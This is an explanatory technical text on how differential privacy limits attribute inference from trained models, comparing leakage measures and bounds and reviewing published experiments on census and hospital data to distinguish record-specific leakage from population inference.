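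| Patients in subgroup | ε | Best membership accuracy | Releases in which non-carriers appear to outnumber carriers | Accuracy of guessing each patient's status from the larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 52.4% | almost none | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 50.2% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 52.4% | 18% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.01 | 50.2% | 46% | 53% |

At ε = 0.1, the noise hides the pattern only partly, and following the larger count is still right 75% of the time. At ε = 0.01, the noise hides it almost completely. Membership attack accuracy depends on ε, not on subgroup size. Someone who knew only ε, or only the results of a membership attack, could not tell which of these subgroups had its pattern exposed.

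The difference follows from the rule for groups of records, which multiplies ε by the number of records added or removed. Reversing a split of 18 carriers and 2 non-carriers means replacing 16 patients, which counts as 32 additions and removals. At ε = 0.1, DP therefore ensures that any release is at most e^3.2, or about 25, times as likely under one split as under the other. For the subgroup of 1,000, the same reversal means replacing 800 patients, and the factor rises to e^160, which is too large to be a limit in practice.

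Small subgroups are not always safe. An attacker who cannot learn anything from the figures for 20 patients on one street may be able to use the figures for the whole town to draw inferences about those patients. Cormode suggests merging narrow categories into broader ones so that each count is large enough for the noise not to matter. The inference works as long as the people on that street resemble the rest of the town.

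DP-SGD scales its noise to the largest gradient that one record can contribute. Any single record's effect on the model therefore doesn't stand out from the noise, but the combined effect of hundreds of records whose gradients point in the same direction can.

### The same attack on survey data

Cormode carried out this kind of attack on real survey records using a naive Bayes classifier, which needs only counts, such as how many married people work in sales. The classifier uses these counts to estimate how common each observable trait is among people with each sensitive value, then picks the value that best fits the target's traits. Cormode added noise to every count to satisfy DP and built the classifier from the noisy counts.

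One dataset contained 30,718 adults from a census-like survey. The attack tried to predict each person's occupation (14 categories) or marital status (seven). Its accuracy fell only gradually as ε decreased, and Cormode describes it as still non-trivial at ε = 0.01. The classifier was about as accurate on people whose records Cormode had held back as on people whose records were used to compute the counts, so this was population inference, with no sign of record-specific leakage.

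An attacker could do considerably better than the average accuracy suggests by acting only on the classifier's confident guesses, which puts some people at greater risk. Cormode looked separately at the people for whom the classifier gave one answer a probability above 80%. They made up about a quarter of the dataset for marital status, but only about 1% for occupation. Across this dataset and a second one about internet use, the guesses for some of these high-confidence groups were right up to 85% of the time. The whole attack took about three seconds on the larger dataset.

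### Is population inference a privacy violation?

Researchers agree that DP allows these inferences but disagree on whether they violate anyone's privacy. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of DP, responded to attacks on machine learning models in a 2016 blog post, *Statistical inference considered harmful*. Jayaraman and Evans, in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, cite the post for the view that statistical inference is just "science" and not a privacy threat.

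Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) defend the same view in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, which responds to a dispute over the US census. The Census Bureau had released trial data from its new system, which used DP. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues used the data to predict people's race or ethnicity with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common a surname is in each ethnic group with the ethnic make-up of the person's area. On about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, the predictions appeared to be as accurate with the DP data as with the published 2010 census data. Kenny and colleagues concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

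Bun and colleagues reply that the result shows the system works as intended. The Bureau publishes census data so that people can learn about the population, and the relationship between name, place and ethnicity is a fact about the population. They compare the BISG prediction to telling a smoker that he has a raised risk of cancer, and write that to call this a violation "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They add that the prediction does not belong to the individual, because it changes if she moves across the country or changes her name.

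This last point is less reassuring than it sounds, because most people do not move or change their names to avoid a prediction, and someone who acts on the prediction will treat it as a fact about the person. But Bun and colleagues are right that the experiment by Kenny and colleagues cannot show a failure of DP. Showing one would require evidence that including people's own records in the census improved predictions about them, and equal accuracy with two versions of the same census does not provide it.

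Cormode argues that an attack is "in the eye of the beholder". An attacker who has confidently inferred someone's private information does not care whether that person took part in the study, and could not have made the inference without the release. Cormode gives the example of a genetic study that costs millions of dollars and has many participants. No attacker would run such a study to predict one person's genes, but once the researchers publish their statistics, anyone can use them to build the classifier for free.

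Cormode measures disclosure by Dalenius's standard, which Dwork and Naor proved that no useful release can always meet. Applied strictly, it would forbid nearly all published research. Jayaraman and Evans propose the more workable test of whether the attacker could have made the same inference without the model. Releasing the model adds no risk of this kind if the population's statistics are already public. Often they are not, and then Jayaraman and Evans consider an attack that beats imputation a legitimate cause for alarm. For example, if Alice's prescriptions include insulin, any doctor could guess that she has diabetes, so the hospital's model makes little difference. The model could make a large difference if it revealed that a harmless-looking combination of prescriptions nearly always goes with a psychiatric diagnosis.

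Part of the disagreement is about what "privacy" means. Kifer and colleagues distinguish privacy, a person's ability to control access to information about themselves, from confidentiality, an organisation's ability to prevent disclosure of the information it has collected. They note that computer scientists often write "privacy" when they mean confidentiality, as in "differential privacy". The Census Bureau can keep every census form confidential and still publish data that help a stranger guess someone's ethnicity. Bun and colleagues defend this kind of confidentiality. Cormode, and Jayaraman and Evans, are concerned with the harm to the person, which is the same whether a correct guess comes from a leaked record or from a pattern.

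Alice cannot prevent the inference by withholding her data, and the two sides also draw opposite conclusions from this. Bun and colleagues argue that an inference that doesn't depend on her record reveals nothing she entrusted to anyone. Jayaraman and Evans conclude that Alice cannot protect herself, so any protection has to come from limiting who can use the model or what it discloses. In the subgroup of 1,000, more than 800 of the 900 carriers would have to withdraw their records before non-carriers outnumbered them, but the hospital could decide not to publish the two counts.

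People on both sides accept that DP quantifies only some facets of privacy. The review by Cummings and colleagues, to which Desfontaines and Evans both contributed, describes this view as well accepted. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) warns policymakers that newcomers can find it contradictory for a privacy method to permit confident guesses about sensitive attributes. It advises policymakers to decide which attacks worry them most, and to add other technologies or rules on data use where DP does not cover those attacks. A hospital that wants to hide the pattern itself needs a different definition of privacy. *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks* (2026) describes one called attribute privacy, in which the secret is a property of the whole dataset, such as the proportion of carriers.

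## How much a person's own attribute value is protected

DP limits record-specific leakage, the part of an attribute guess that depends on the person's own record. This limit is easy to misread because most published values of ε are for adding or removing a whole record, while an attribute attacker wants to know which value a record holds.

### Attribute advantage

In the attribute game, Yeom and colleagues measure record-specific leakage by the attribute advantage:

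attribute advantage = Pr(correct guess | training record) − Pr(correct guess | fresh record)

If an attack correctly infers whether a patient has diabetes for 85% of patients in the training data and 80% of patients outside it, its attribute advantage is 0.05. The 80% comes from population inference and lucky guesses.

Any attribute attack can also serve as a membership attack. An attacker who has Alice's complete record and wants to know whether it was in the training data can hide the diabetes field, run the attribute attack on the rest, and answer "member" if the attack fills in the field correctly. The true positive rate is the attribute attack's success rate on training records, and the false positive rate is its success rate on fresh ones. The membership advantage therefore equals the attribute advantage, so any limit on membership advantage also applies to attribute advantage. For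 independent records and a substitute ε of 1, the limit is 0.46.

Converting a membership attack into an attribute attack is less efficient than the reverse. An attacker with a good membership attack can fill in the missing field in Alice's record at random and test whether the resulting record was in the training data. If the field has m possible values, a random guess is right with probability 1/m, so this method keeps 1/m of the membership advantage, or half for a yes/no field. Yeom and colleagues take this to suggest that attribute inference may be the harder attack.

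They also calculate the advantage of the attack that tries every possible value. Say the hospital's model predicts length of stay, its errors follow a normal distribution, and half of all patients have the condition in question. If the condition shifts the prediction by τ days, and the errors have standard deviation s₁ on training patients and s₂ on fresh ones, the attribute advantage is

Φ(τ / 2s₁) − Φ(τ / 2s₂)

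With s₁ = 1 day, s₂ = 2 days and a shift of two days, the attacker is right about 84% of the time on training patients and 69% on patients outside the training set, an advantage of 0.15. With a shift of ten days, both figures exceed 99% and the advantage falls below 0.01. The attacker can then infer the condition of almost every patient, but training on a patient's own record adds little to the attacker's accuracy.

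An attacker can inflate this score by deliberately answering wrongly whenever a record seems not to be in the training data. Yeom and colleagues accept this because an attacker who can do it has already detected membership. They also define an alternative score that subtracts the success rate of the best guess someone could make from the other fields and the population's statistics, without access to the model. They don't use it in their own analysis because an accurate model would score highly even if it exposed members and non-members equally.

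### From a stated ε to a belief about one value

Converting an add/remove guarantee to cover a change in Alice's diabetes field doubles ε and raises δ. Pradhan and colleagues explain that the rule for groups of records turns an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) into a substitute guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)·δ). At ε = 1, δ grows by a factor of 3.7. At ε = 8, it grows by a factor of nearly 3,000, so a δ of 0.00001 becomes 0.03.

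At the same δ, the substitute ε can be more than double the add/remove ε. The training run in an earlier example had μ = 1, which developers could report as ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 0.00001. Suppose every step of that run uses all the records. Removing a record moves the sum of clipped gradients by at most C, but replacing it can move the sum by 2C if the old and new gradients both have length C and point in opposite directions. This doubles μ to 2 and raises ε to about 10 at the same δ. The group rule gives ε ≈ 8.8 with a δ about 80 times larger, but calculating ε directly at that larger δ gives about 7.7. Pradhan and colleagues recommend calculating the substitute guarantee directly and share code for doing so.

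Other researchers have started to choose their adjacency with this in mind. *Learning Privately from Graphs* (2026) uses substitute adjacency for the nodes of a network and cites Pradhan and colleagues as the reason. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that its main method, which compares datasets in which one record replaces another of the same class, protects the values in a record but not the fact that someone took part. To protect participation too, the method has to add noise to the number of records in each class.

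Once the substitute ε is known, it gives a limit on what an informed attacker can come to believe. Suppose this attacker knows every other patient's record and all of Alice's fields except diabetes, and from all this puts her chance of having it at p = 10%. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e^ε, so

belief after ≤ e^ε·p / (1 − p + e^ε·p)

The attacker's belief can rise to at most 23% at a substitute ε of 1, and to 45% at a substitute ε of 2. If the hospital's software reports ε = 1 under add/remove adjacency, the 45% limit applies.

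Neither belief reaches 50%, so the attacker's best answer is still "no diabetes", which is right 90% of the time, as it was before they saw the model. Accuracy can improve only when e^ε exceeds 9, which requires a substitute ε above about 2.2. Smaller changes in belief can still do harm, since an insurer might well quote a different premium to someone with a 45% chance of diabetes than to someone with a 10% chance.

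### Tests with inserted records

Pradhan and colleagues tested whether training leaks more than the add/remove figure indicates. They trained thousands of models in paired scenarios that differed by one record, with half the models using a target record and half using a test record in its place. An attacker then tried to tell from the final model which of the two records had been used. The attacker's error rates give a lower bound on the true ε. If this bound exceeds the add/remove ε, the add/remove figure overstates the protection against this kind of attacker.

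In the most artificial test, all other records had gradients of zero, and the two competing records had gradients of length C pointing in opposite directions. The measured leakage was above the add/remove ε and close to the substitute ε.

In more realistic tests, Pradhan and colleagues took an image classifier pretrained on a large public dataset and fine-tuned its last layer on 500 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset. Their strongest attacker, who could insert gradients directly, chose the parameter that normally changes least during training and pushed it by C in one direction or the other. The leakage again exceeded the add/remove ε and closely followed the substitute ε.

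Weaker attackers could insert only a record. They used an image designed to produce a gradient opposed to the target's, the target image with a wrong label, or an ordinary photograph from outside the training data. All three produced leakage above the add/remove ε when each training step used a large share of the data. The attacks worked less well at lower sampling rates and late in training. Inserted records also pushed leakage above the add/remove ε in a text classifier fine-tuned on 5,000 sentences from film reviews.

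The results were different for a small network trained from scratch on Purchase-100, a dataset of shopping records. None of the inserted records produced leakage above the add/remove ε, although inserted gradients still did. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the add/remove guarantee was sufficient against inserted records in this setting. However, their method can underestimate leakage. At the lowest sampling rate in the photograph tests, the estimates were still rising after 2,500 training runs, so more runs might have revealed more leakage.

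The measured leakage did not contradict the theory, because an add/remove ε is not a guarantee about substitutions. None of the tests changed only one ordinary field, such as diabetes status. The mislabelled photograph comes closest, because it differs from the original only in its label, the one value that label-only DP protects. The other inserted records replaced the whole image, which gave the attacker more freedom to create a large difference.

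### How far one value moves a gradient

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*. In their experiments, DP-SGD protects attributes better than it protects membership.

Their attacker knows all the other records, sees the model after every training step, and has to work out which value the target's sensitive field holds. At each step t, Cherubin and colleagues take every record in the batch and calculate its clipped gradient for each possible value of that field. R_t is the largest distance they find between two gradients of the same record. They combine these distances over all T steps into ‖R‖ = √(R₁² + … + R_T²), and show that approximately

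advantage ≤ erf(q·‖R‖ / (2√2·σ·C))

Here q is the sampling rate, and erf is the error function, which rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Advantage is the attacker's improvement over the best guess from prior knowledge, divided by the largest improvement possible. The approximation works well when the noise is large, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using it for σ below 1.

R_t cannot exceed 2C, because clipping limits each gradient's length to C. If R_t equals 2C at every step, the formula gives the paper's limit for membership inference. The paper's version of the membership game is also a substitution, in which the attacker must work out which of two complete records the model was trained on.

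For the first section's run of 10,000 steps, with a 1% sampling rate and σ = 4, the formula limits the membership advantage to about 0.20, so an attacker choosing between two equally likely records is right at most 60% of the time. If changing the diabetes field never moves a gradient by more than 0.2C, the limit for that field is only 0.02, or 51% accuracy, with the same noise and the same stated ε.

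Cherubin and colleagues measured these distances on US census records, with age as the sensitive attribute, and on shopping records, where the sensitive attribute was whether a customer had bought a particular item. For the most accurate model trained on the census records, an attacker choosing between two equally likely options could be right at most 53% of the time about the attribute and 56% about membership. For the shopping records, the limits were 51% and 57%. An attacker who wrongly flagged at most 10% of non-buyers could find at most 11% of buyers, hardly better than flagging people at random. The corresponding limit for finding members was 23%.

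These results are compatible with those of Pradhan and colleagues. Removing a record changes the gradient sum by the length of that record's gradient, which is at most C. Changing a value in the record changes the sum by the distance between the record's old and new gradients, which ranges from 0 to 2C. Pradhan and colleagues designed records to make this distance as large as possible, while Cherubin and colleagues measured it for ordinary records, where changing one of many fields often barely changes the gradient. As a rough guide, an attribute is better protected than the add/remove ε suggests if changing it moves gradients by less than C, and worse protected if it moves them by more.

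Nobody can assume the smaller distance before training. Cherubin and colleagues describe a model whose gradient has length C in one direction for one value of the attribute and length C in the opposite direction for the other, which makes attribute inference exactly as easy as membership inference. They show that no analysis can rule this case out without assumptions about the gradients, so any lower limit has to come from the actual data and model.

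Calculating such a limit takes considerable computation. With age as the sensitive attribute, developers must calculate 73 gradients for each record in the batch at every step. An approximate method cuts the extra computation roughly tenfold with little loss of precision. The limit applies only to that attribute and that training run. Cherubin and colleagues argue that publishing the limit does not reveal anyone's attribute, because the calculation tries every possible value regardless of which one is true, but they warn that it can reveal membership. A hospital that has not calculated this limit should rely on the substitute ε.

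### Reconstruction robustness and reconstruction advantage

In 2022 Balle, Cherubin and Hayes introduced reconstruction robustness, the highest probability that an attacker trying to recover all or part of a record comes within a chosen error of the truth. Attribute inference is the special case in which the attacker must guess a single field exactly.

Reconstruction robustness doesn't subtract a baseline for what an attacker could infer without the model, and Guerra-Balboa and colleagues show that this can be misleading. They ran an imputation attack that predicts a person's race from census records, or ethnicity from Texas hospital records, using a classifier trained on other people's data. The attack never uses the target model, yet its reconstruction scores were 0.81 for race and 0.73 for ethnicity, which would normally indicate a serious leak.

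The existing limits on reconstruction robustness also assume that the attacker knows nothing specific about the target. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested this with DP-SGD on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The attacker knew 999 of the images and had to pick the last one from eight candidates. The limits held when the attacker had no further information, but failed when the attacker also knew which digit the image showed, because part of the attacker's success then came from that knowledge.

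Guerra-Balboa and colleagues propose reconstruction advantage instead. They measure the attack's success when the target's record is in the training data, then subtract the same attack's success against the same target when another record from the same distribution replaces the target's. The hint helps the attacker in both cases, so the subtraction removes most of its effect. It removes all of the effect of imputation, and the two attacks that had scored 0.81 and 0.73 both score 0. For attribute inference, reconstruction advantage matches the attribute advantage of Yeom and colleagues, so it also leaves out population inference.

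The limit on reconstruction advantage is

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1) · (1 − κ)

where ε is for substitute adjacency and κ is the probability that two independent draws give the same record. If the only two candidates are Alice's record with diabetes, at 10%, and without it, at 90%, then κ = 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit falls from 0.46 to 0.08, because another draw would usually have produced the same value anyway. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues found that their best attacks on DP-SGD came close to the general limit when the attacker had information about the target.

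### One limit for several attacks

Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, use the trade-off curve f to limit all three kinds of attack with one formula:

success ≤ 1 − f(baseline)

The baseline is the success rate of the best guess an informed attacker can make from prior knowledge alone. To see why the formula works, suppose the hospital had trained its model without Alice's record. The model would not depend on her record, so an attacker who already knew everyone else's records could do no better than the baseline. The attacker's success rate without her record therefore corresponds to a false positive rate, and the trade-off curve limits how much adding her record can raise that success rate.

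The formula works with a curve for either adjacency, because it compares a model trained on Alice's record with one trained without it. For an attribute with two equally likely values and an add/remove guarantee of ε = 1 with δ = 0, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 82%. Doubling ε to convert to a substitute guarantee is also valid, but gives a looser bound of 88%. Treating the add/remove guarantee as a substitute guarantee without converting it would wrongly give 73%.

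When some values of an attribute are much more likely than others, the general formula can give a higher limit on the attacker's accuracy than necessary. If Alice's chance of diabetes is 10%, the baseline accuracy is 90%, and the formula's limit at ε = 1 is 96%. Kulynych and colleagues derive a stricter limit for attributes with two possible values, using substitute adjacency. At a substitute ε of 1, their limit is 90%, which matches the earlier result that "no diabetes" remains the attacker's best answer.

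Using the whole curve also reduces the noise needed to reach a given level of risk. Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise with their formula than with an older method based on Rényi DP, a variant of DP often used in privacy accounting. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and required that an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record be no more than 0.15 above any baseline. The model was 52% accurate with the older method, barely better than choosing between the two labels at random, and 70% accurate with the new one.

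The improvement comes entirely from a better calculation. Both models meet the 0.15 limit, but the older method added more noise than the limit required. The more accurate model therefore has a larger ε and protects its training records somewhat less than the noisier one. For the state-level data from the 2020 US census, the same approach lowers the calculated maximum rise in an attacker's success from 73 percentage points to 52. A calculation from ε and δ alone gives more than 99.

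### What each measure subtracts

An extreme example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose the hospital publishes only Alice's diabetes status, after flipping it with a probability of 27%. This satisfies DP with a substitute ε of 1. If her prior chance of diabetes is 10%, an attacker who believes the published status is right 73% of the time, while one who ignores it and always answers "no" is right 90% of the time.

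| Measure | What it subtracts | Score for believing the published value | Score for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute advantage (Yeom and colleagues) | The same attack's success on people outside the training data | 0.08 | 0 |
| Advantage in Cherubin and colleagues | The best guess from prior knowledge, at the prior that helps the attacker most (here 50%), then rescaled | 0.46 | 0 |
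| Reconstruction robustness | Nothing | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Reconstruction advantage (Guerra-Balboa and colleagues) | The same attack's success when another record replaces the target's | 0.08 | 0 |
| Advantage in Kulynych and colleagues | The best guess from prior knowledge | −0.17 | 0 |

An attacker who believes the published value exploits Alice's record, so attribute advantage and reconstruction advantage are both positive. The attacker would have been right more often by ignoring the published value, so the score in the last row is negative. Under reconstruction robustness, an attacker who learned nothing from the hospital scores higher than one who believes the published value.

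Kulynych and colleagues warn that organisations can make a release look safer by choosing an unrealistically low baseline. They suggest modelling different attackers separately. A marketer who targets nobody in particular might guess someone's HIV status from how common HIV is in the population, while a journalist might also use the person's demographics. For Alice, the appropriate baseline is the best guess an attacker could make from her other fields and everyone else's records.

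## How to measure attribute leakage and what differential privacy changed

To guess correctly whether Alice has diabetes, an attacker can draw on what they already know, patterns the model learned from other patients, and traces of her own record in the model. Measuring how much each source contributes to a real attack requires an experiment.

### The test

The hospital can run this test on its own model before releasing it:

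1. Decide what data the attacker already has, such as 500 complete patient records from the same region, none of them in the model's training data.
2. Train an imputation model on those 500 records alone, to predict diabetes from the other fields.
3. Build the attack from the same 500 records plus access to the hospital's model.
4. Run both the imputation model and the attack on a group of training patients (members) and on an equally large group from the same population whom the hospital kept out of training (non-members).
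5. In each run, rank the patients by how confident the attacker is that they have diabetes, take the top 100, and calculate the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of those 100 who really have it.

Suppose the imputation model has a PPV of 40% on both members and non-members, while the attack has a PPV of 60% on members and 58% on non-members. For members, access to the target model adds 20 percentage points over imputation. Only 2 of those points are record-specific leakage, because the attack does almost as well on non-members. DP limits those 2 points but provides no guarantee about the other 18.

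The imputation model never uses the hospital's model, so it should do about equally well on members and non-members. If it doesn't, the groups probably differ in some other way, such as year of admission, and the comparison is unfair. Related records can also make the comparison unfair. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, advise removing all of a person's records, not just one, before treating that person as a non-member.

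### Finding 100 people among 10,000

Jayaraman and Evans published the most detailed example of this test in 2022, using two data sets they built from public records. Texas-100X has 925,128 patient records from 441 Texas hospitals in 2006, and the model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has about 1.7 million people from a 2019 US census survey, and the model predicts whether someone earns more than $90,000 a year. The attacker tries to find Hispanic patients in Texas-100X, who make up 28% of the records, and Asian people in Census19, who make up 6%.

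For each data set, Jayaraman and Evans trained a neural network with two hidden layers on 50,000 records. The attacker then had to pick 100 out of 10,000 people from the training data. Picking at random would give a PPV of about 0.28 on Texas-100X and 0.06 on Census19. The attacker also had 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records from the same population as the training data, none of which were used in training.

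Average accuracy would be a poor score for this task, since always answering "not Hispanic" is right 72% of the time. Jayaraman and Evans calculated it for four black-box attacks, and in three of four comparisons, three of the attacks did worse than always giving the most common answer. When the target was race in Census19, the most common answer was right 78% of the time and imputation 82%, while two of the attacks were right only 6% of the time. The best attack weighted the model's confidence by the imputation model's estimates and was about as accurate as imputation alone.

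Black-box attacks did little better when Jayaraman and Evans measured their positive predictive value (PPV). Their attack fills in "Hispanic" for every patient and ranks the patients by the model's confidence in the procedure each patient actually had. On its own, this did no better than picking patients at random. They also trained a decision tree to combine the model's confidence with the imputation estimate. For an attacker with 5,000 records, the tree's PPV on Texas-100X was 0.60, against 0.62 for imputation alone, and the tree had learned to ignore the model's confidence almost completely. Attackers with 500 or 50 records usually gained from combining the two, but most of these gains were within the margin of error.

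### An attack on the neurons

Jayaraman and Evans also designed a white-box attack, which was more successful. The attacker takes their own records, whose ethnicity they know, sets the ethnicity field to "Hispanic" in all of them, and runs them through the model. Because that field is now the same in every input, any difference between patients in a neuron's activation has to come from the other fields. The attacker finds the ten neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with actually being Hispanic, then scores each target using a weighted average of those ten activations.

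The table shows the PPV for the top 100 guesses. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

| Data set | Attacker's records | Imputation | White-box attack, no DP | White-box attack, DP with ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas-100X | 5,000 | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.49 ± 0.03 |
| Texas-100X | 500 | 0.39 ± 0.03 | 0.52 ± 0.03 | 0.48 ± 0.05 |
| Texas-100X | 50 | 0.24 ± 0.01 | 0.47 ± 0.05 | 0.46 ± 0.04 |
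| Census19 | 5,000 | 0.91 ± 0.03 | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 0.88 ± 0.03 |
| Census19 | 500 | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.85 ± 0.04 |
| Census19 | 50 | 0.55 ± 0.06 | 0.67 ± 0.06 | 0.76 ± 0.06 |

An attacker with 5,000 records hardly needs the model, since imputation alone beats the white-box attack on both data sets. With fewer records, imputation gets much worse, while the white-box attack mostly maintains its performance. On Texas-100X, an attacker with 500 patient records who multiplied the white-box score by the imputation estimate reached 0.62, the same as imputation alone with 5,000 records.

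Unrepresentative records can weaken imputation as much as having few records. When the attacker's 5,000 records came only from the smallest Texas hospitals, where about 19% of patients were Hispanic, imputation fell to 0.44 while the white-box attack stayed at 0.49.

The white-box attack revealed something about a few patients even to an attacker who already had 5,000 representative records. On average, 76 of the 10,000 candidates in Texas-100X scored above 0.9 in the attack even though the imputation model gave them a low probability of being Hispanic. About 39 of those 76 (51%) were Hispanic, nearly twice the base rate.

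Some of the largest gaps in the table are largely due to a poor baseline. On Census19, imputation scored 0.25 with 500 records but 0.55 with 50, so an attacker with 500 records could have more than doubled their score by using only 50 of them. A fair baseline for this attacker is therefore at least 0.55, and the model adds at most 0.27 rather than 0.57. The baseline is also poor on Texas-100X, where imputation with 50 records did worse than picking at random.

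### The same attack under differential privacy

Jayaraman and Evans then trained both networks with DP at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. On Texas-100X, the attacker with 50 records scored 0.46 instead of 0.47, which is still almost twice the 0.24 for imputation. The drop with 500 records, from 0.52 to 0.48, is within the margin of error.

DP training lowered the Texas-100X model's accuracy from 46% to 30% on new patients and from 61% to 30% on training patients. Because this closed the gap between the two groups, the advantage of the simplest membership attack fell from about 0.15 to about 0, by the result of Yeom and colleagues in the first section. The attribute attack still worked as well as before. The Census19 model's accuracy on new people was 86% both with and without DP.

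On Census19, the attack appeared to improve. With 50 records, its PPV rose from 0.67 ± 0.06 to 0.76 ± 0.06. These ranges overlap, so this rise alone could be chance. But Jayaraman and Evans tried nine combinations of sample size and data source, and the PPV rose in seven, stayed the same in two and fell in none. The clearest rise was for attackers with 50 records from the most populous areas, from 0.64 ± 0.09 to 0.82 ± 0.07.

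Jayaraman and Evans suggest that the noise may have strengthened the link between some neurons and the sensitive value, even while hiding individual records. The average correlation between the ten chosen neurons and being Asian rose from 0.29 ± 0.06 to 0.38 ± 0.07, while Texas-100X showed no significant change. This explanation is plausible but weakly supported, because the two correlation ranges overlap and the figures are for an attacker with 5,000 records, whose PPV barely changed. Jayaraman and Evans also don't explain why noise would have this effect on one data set and not the other.

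### Did the attack need the targets' own records?

For the models trained with DP, Jayaraman and Evans also ran the attacks on people outside the training data. With 5,000 records, the white-box attack scored 0.49 ± 0.03 on members and 0.48 ± 0.02 on non-members of Texas-100X, and 0.88 ± 0.03 and 0.89 ± 0.04 on Census19. The scores were nearly the same for both groups, so the attack was doing population inference. The largest gap was on Texas-100X, where the attack that multiplies the white-box score by the imputation estimate scored 0.62 ± 0.04 on members and 0.55 ± 0.02 on non-members. That gap might be a little record-specific leakage, which ε = 1 allows, or chance.

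Jayaraman and Evans don't report this comparison for the models trained without DP, so the study doesn't establish how much record-specific leakage DP removed. A separate experiment suggests that there was little to remove. They deleted from the training data the records of the roughly 39 Hispanic patients whom the white-box attack had exposed and imputation had missed, then retrained the model without DP. About 23 of the 39 were still exposed. On Census19, about two of the three exposed people were still exposed.

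The 15 or so Texas patients who were no longer exposed may have benefited from the deletion. But about 11 other patients became exposed for the first time, so the group seems to change somewhat between training runs. Jayaraman and Evans had also picked the 39 for their extreme scores, some of which would probably have been lower in any new run. Retraining on the same records with different random choices would have separated these explanations, but the study did not include this control.

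The study covers two data sets, one type of network, and one privacy budget, with race or ethnicity as the sensitive attribute. Little research has directly followed up on its DP results. In their 2026 survey, Capano and colleagues still rely on it alone for the finding that DP noise can strengthen correlations between neurons and sensitive attributes.

### When black-box attacks beat imputation

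Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz (2025) revisited the black-box results in *Disparate Privacy Vulnerability*. They reran the imputation and neuron attacks on ordinary networks trained on Texas-100X and Census19, with sex and marital status as the secret attributes. They selected training records to vary how strongly the secret attribute correlated with the outcome the model predicts. Two black-box attacks did better as this correlation grew stronger.

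This is expected, because a black-box attacker sees only how the secret attribute changes the model's prediction. Ethnicity may have little to do with which operation a patient needs, but diabetes could matter a lot for readmission. So the hospital shouldn't assume that hiding its model's parameters will keep patients' diabetes secret.

Kabir and colleagues also showed how an attacker can find the groups most at risk without knowing anyone's sensitive attribute. The attacker queries the model about each person twice, once as married and once as single. In groups where marital status strongly predicts income, "married" raises the model's confidence for high earners and "single" raises it for low earners. The attacker plots the two confidence scores against each other, fits separate lines for high and low earners, and targets the groups where the angle between the lines is wide.

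They tested this on Adult, an older census data set, without adjusting any correlations. Over the whole data set, the better black-box attack was right 71% of the time, compared with 74% for imputation from well-matched data. When attackers used several attributes to target the most exposed tenth of people, the attack was right 87% of the time and imputation 78%, so access to the model gave attackers a real advantage against this group that didn't show in the overall average.

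### How strong the baseline should be

Kabir and colleagues argue that imputation from well-matched data is an unrealistically strong baseline, because an outsider rarely has a sample that mirrors the private training data. In the Adult dataset, about half the training records had the sensitive value. When only 10% or 20% of the attacker's records had it, imputation performed worse than both black-box attacks, however many records the attacker had. They recommend imputation from imperfect data as the baseline.

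Francis and Wagner recommend the opposite. They study anonymised tables rather than trained models, and want the baseline to be the best prediction anyone could make from all the original data except the target's own record. No attacker has such data, but the baseline is meant to measure how much could be inferred about a person without using that person's record, and a weak predictor would underestimate it.

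In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that predicts doses of the drug warfarin. They concluded that the model leaked private information because their attack was 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value was. But the attack was only 3% more precise on patients in the training data than on patients outside it. A similar problem affected the US Census Bureau's evidence that its 2010 data exposed people's race and ethnicity. Francis showed in 2022 that guessing the majority group in each census block did better than the Bureau's attack.

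The two recommendations suit different purposes. To measure what a particular attacker would gain from a model's release, the hospital should compare the attack with the best imputation possible from that attacker's data. To measure what including Alice's record added, it should use a baseline that captures population patterns as fully as possible, or run the same attack on non-members. An attack can pass one test and fail the other, as the neuron attack on the DP models did.

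### Attacks that work on only a few people

An attack may be useless against most people and nearly certain about a few. In a revised analysis in 2023, the Census Bureau found that it could predict race and ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. Precision is another name for PPV. Francis and Wagner combine it with recall, which they define as the share of targets about whom the attacker makes a guess at all. For precision P and recall R, their score is

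PRC = P · (1 − (log R / log R_min)^α)

with default settings of R_min = 0.0001 and α = 3. If the attacker guesses about everyone, the score equals the precision. At a recall of 1% it is still 87.5% of the precision, and it falls steeply only when the attacker can guess about fewer than one person in several hundred. They calculate the best score for the attack and for the baseline, and combine them into an anonymity loss coefficient:

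ALC = (PRC of attack − PRC of baseline) / (1 − PRC of baseline)

A score of 0 means the attack does no better than the baseline, and 1 means it is perfect. Francis and Wagner regard any score below 0.5 as safe, but that threshold is a judgement rather than a result.

Jayaraman and Evans's attackers guessed about 100 people in 10,000, a recall of 1%. For the attacker with 50 records and the Texas-100X model trained with DP, the same attack has an ALC of 0.24 when the baseline is imputation from those 50 records and −0.31 when it is imputation from 5,000 records.

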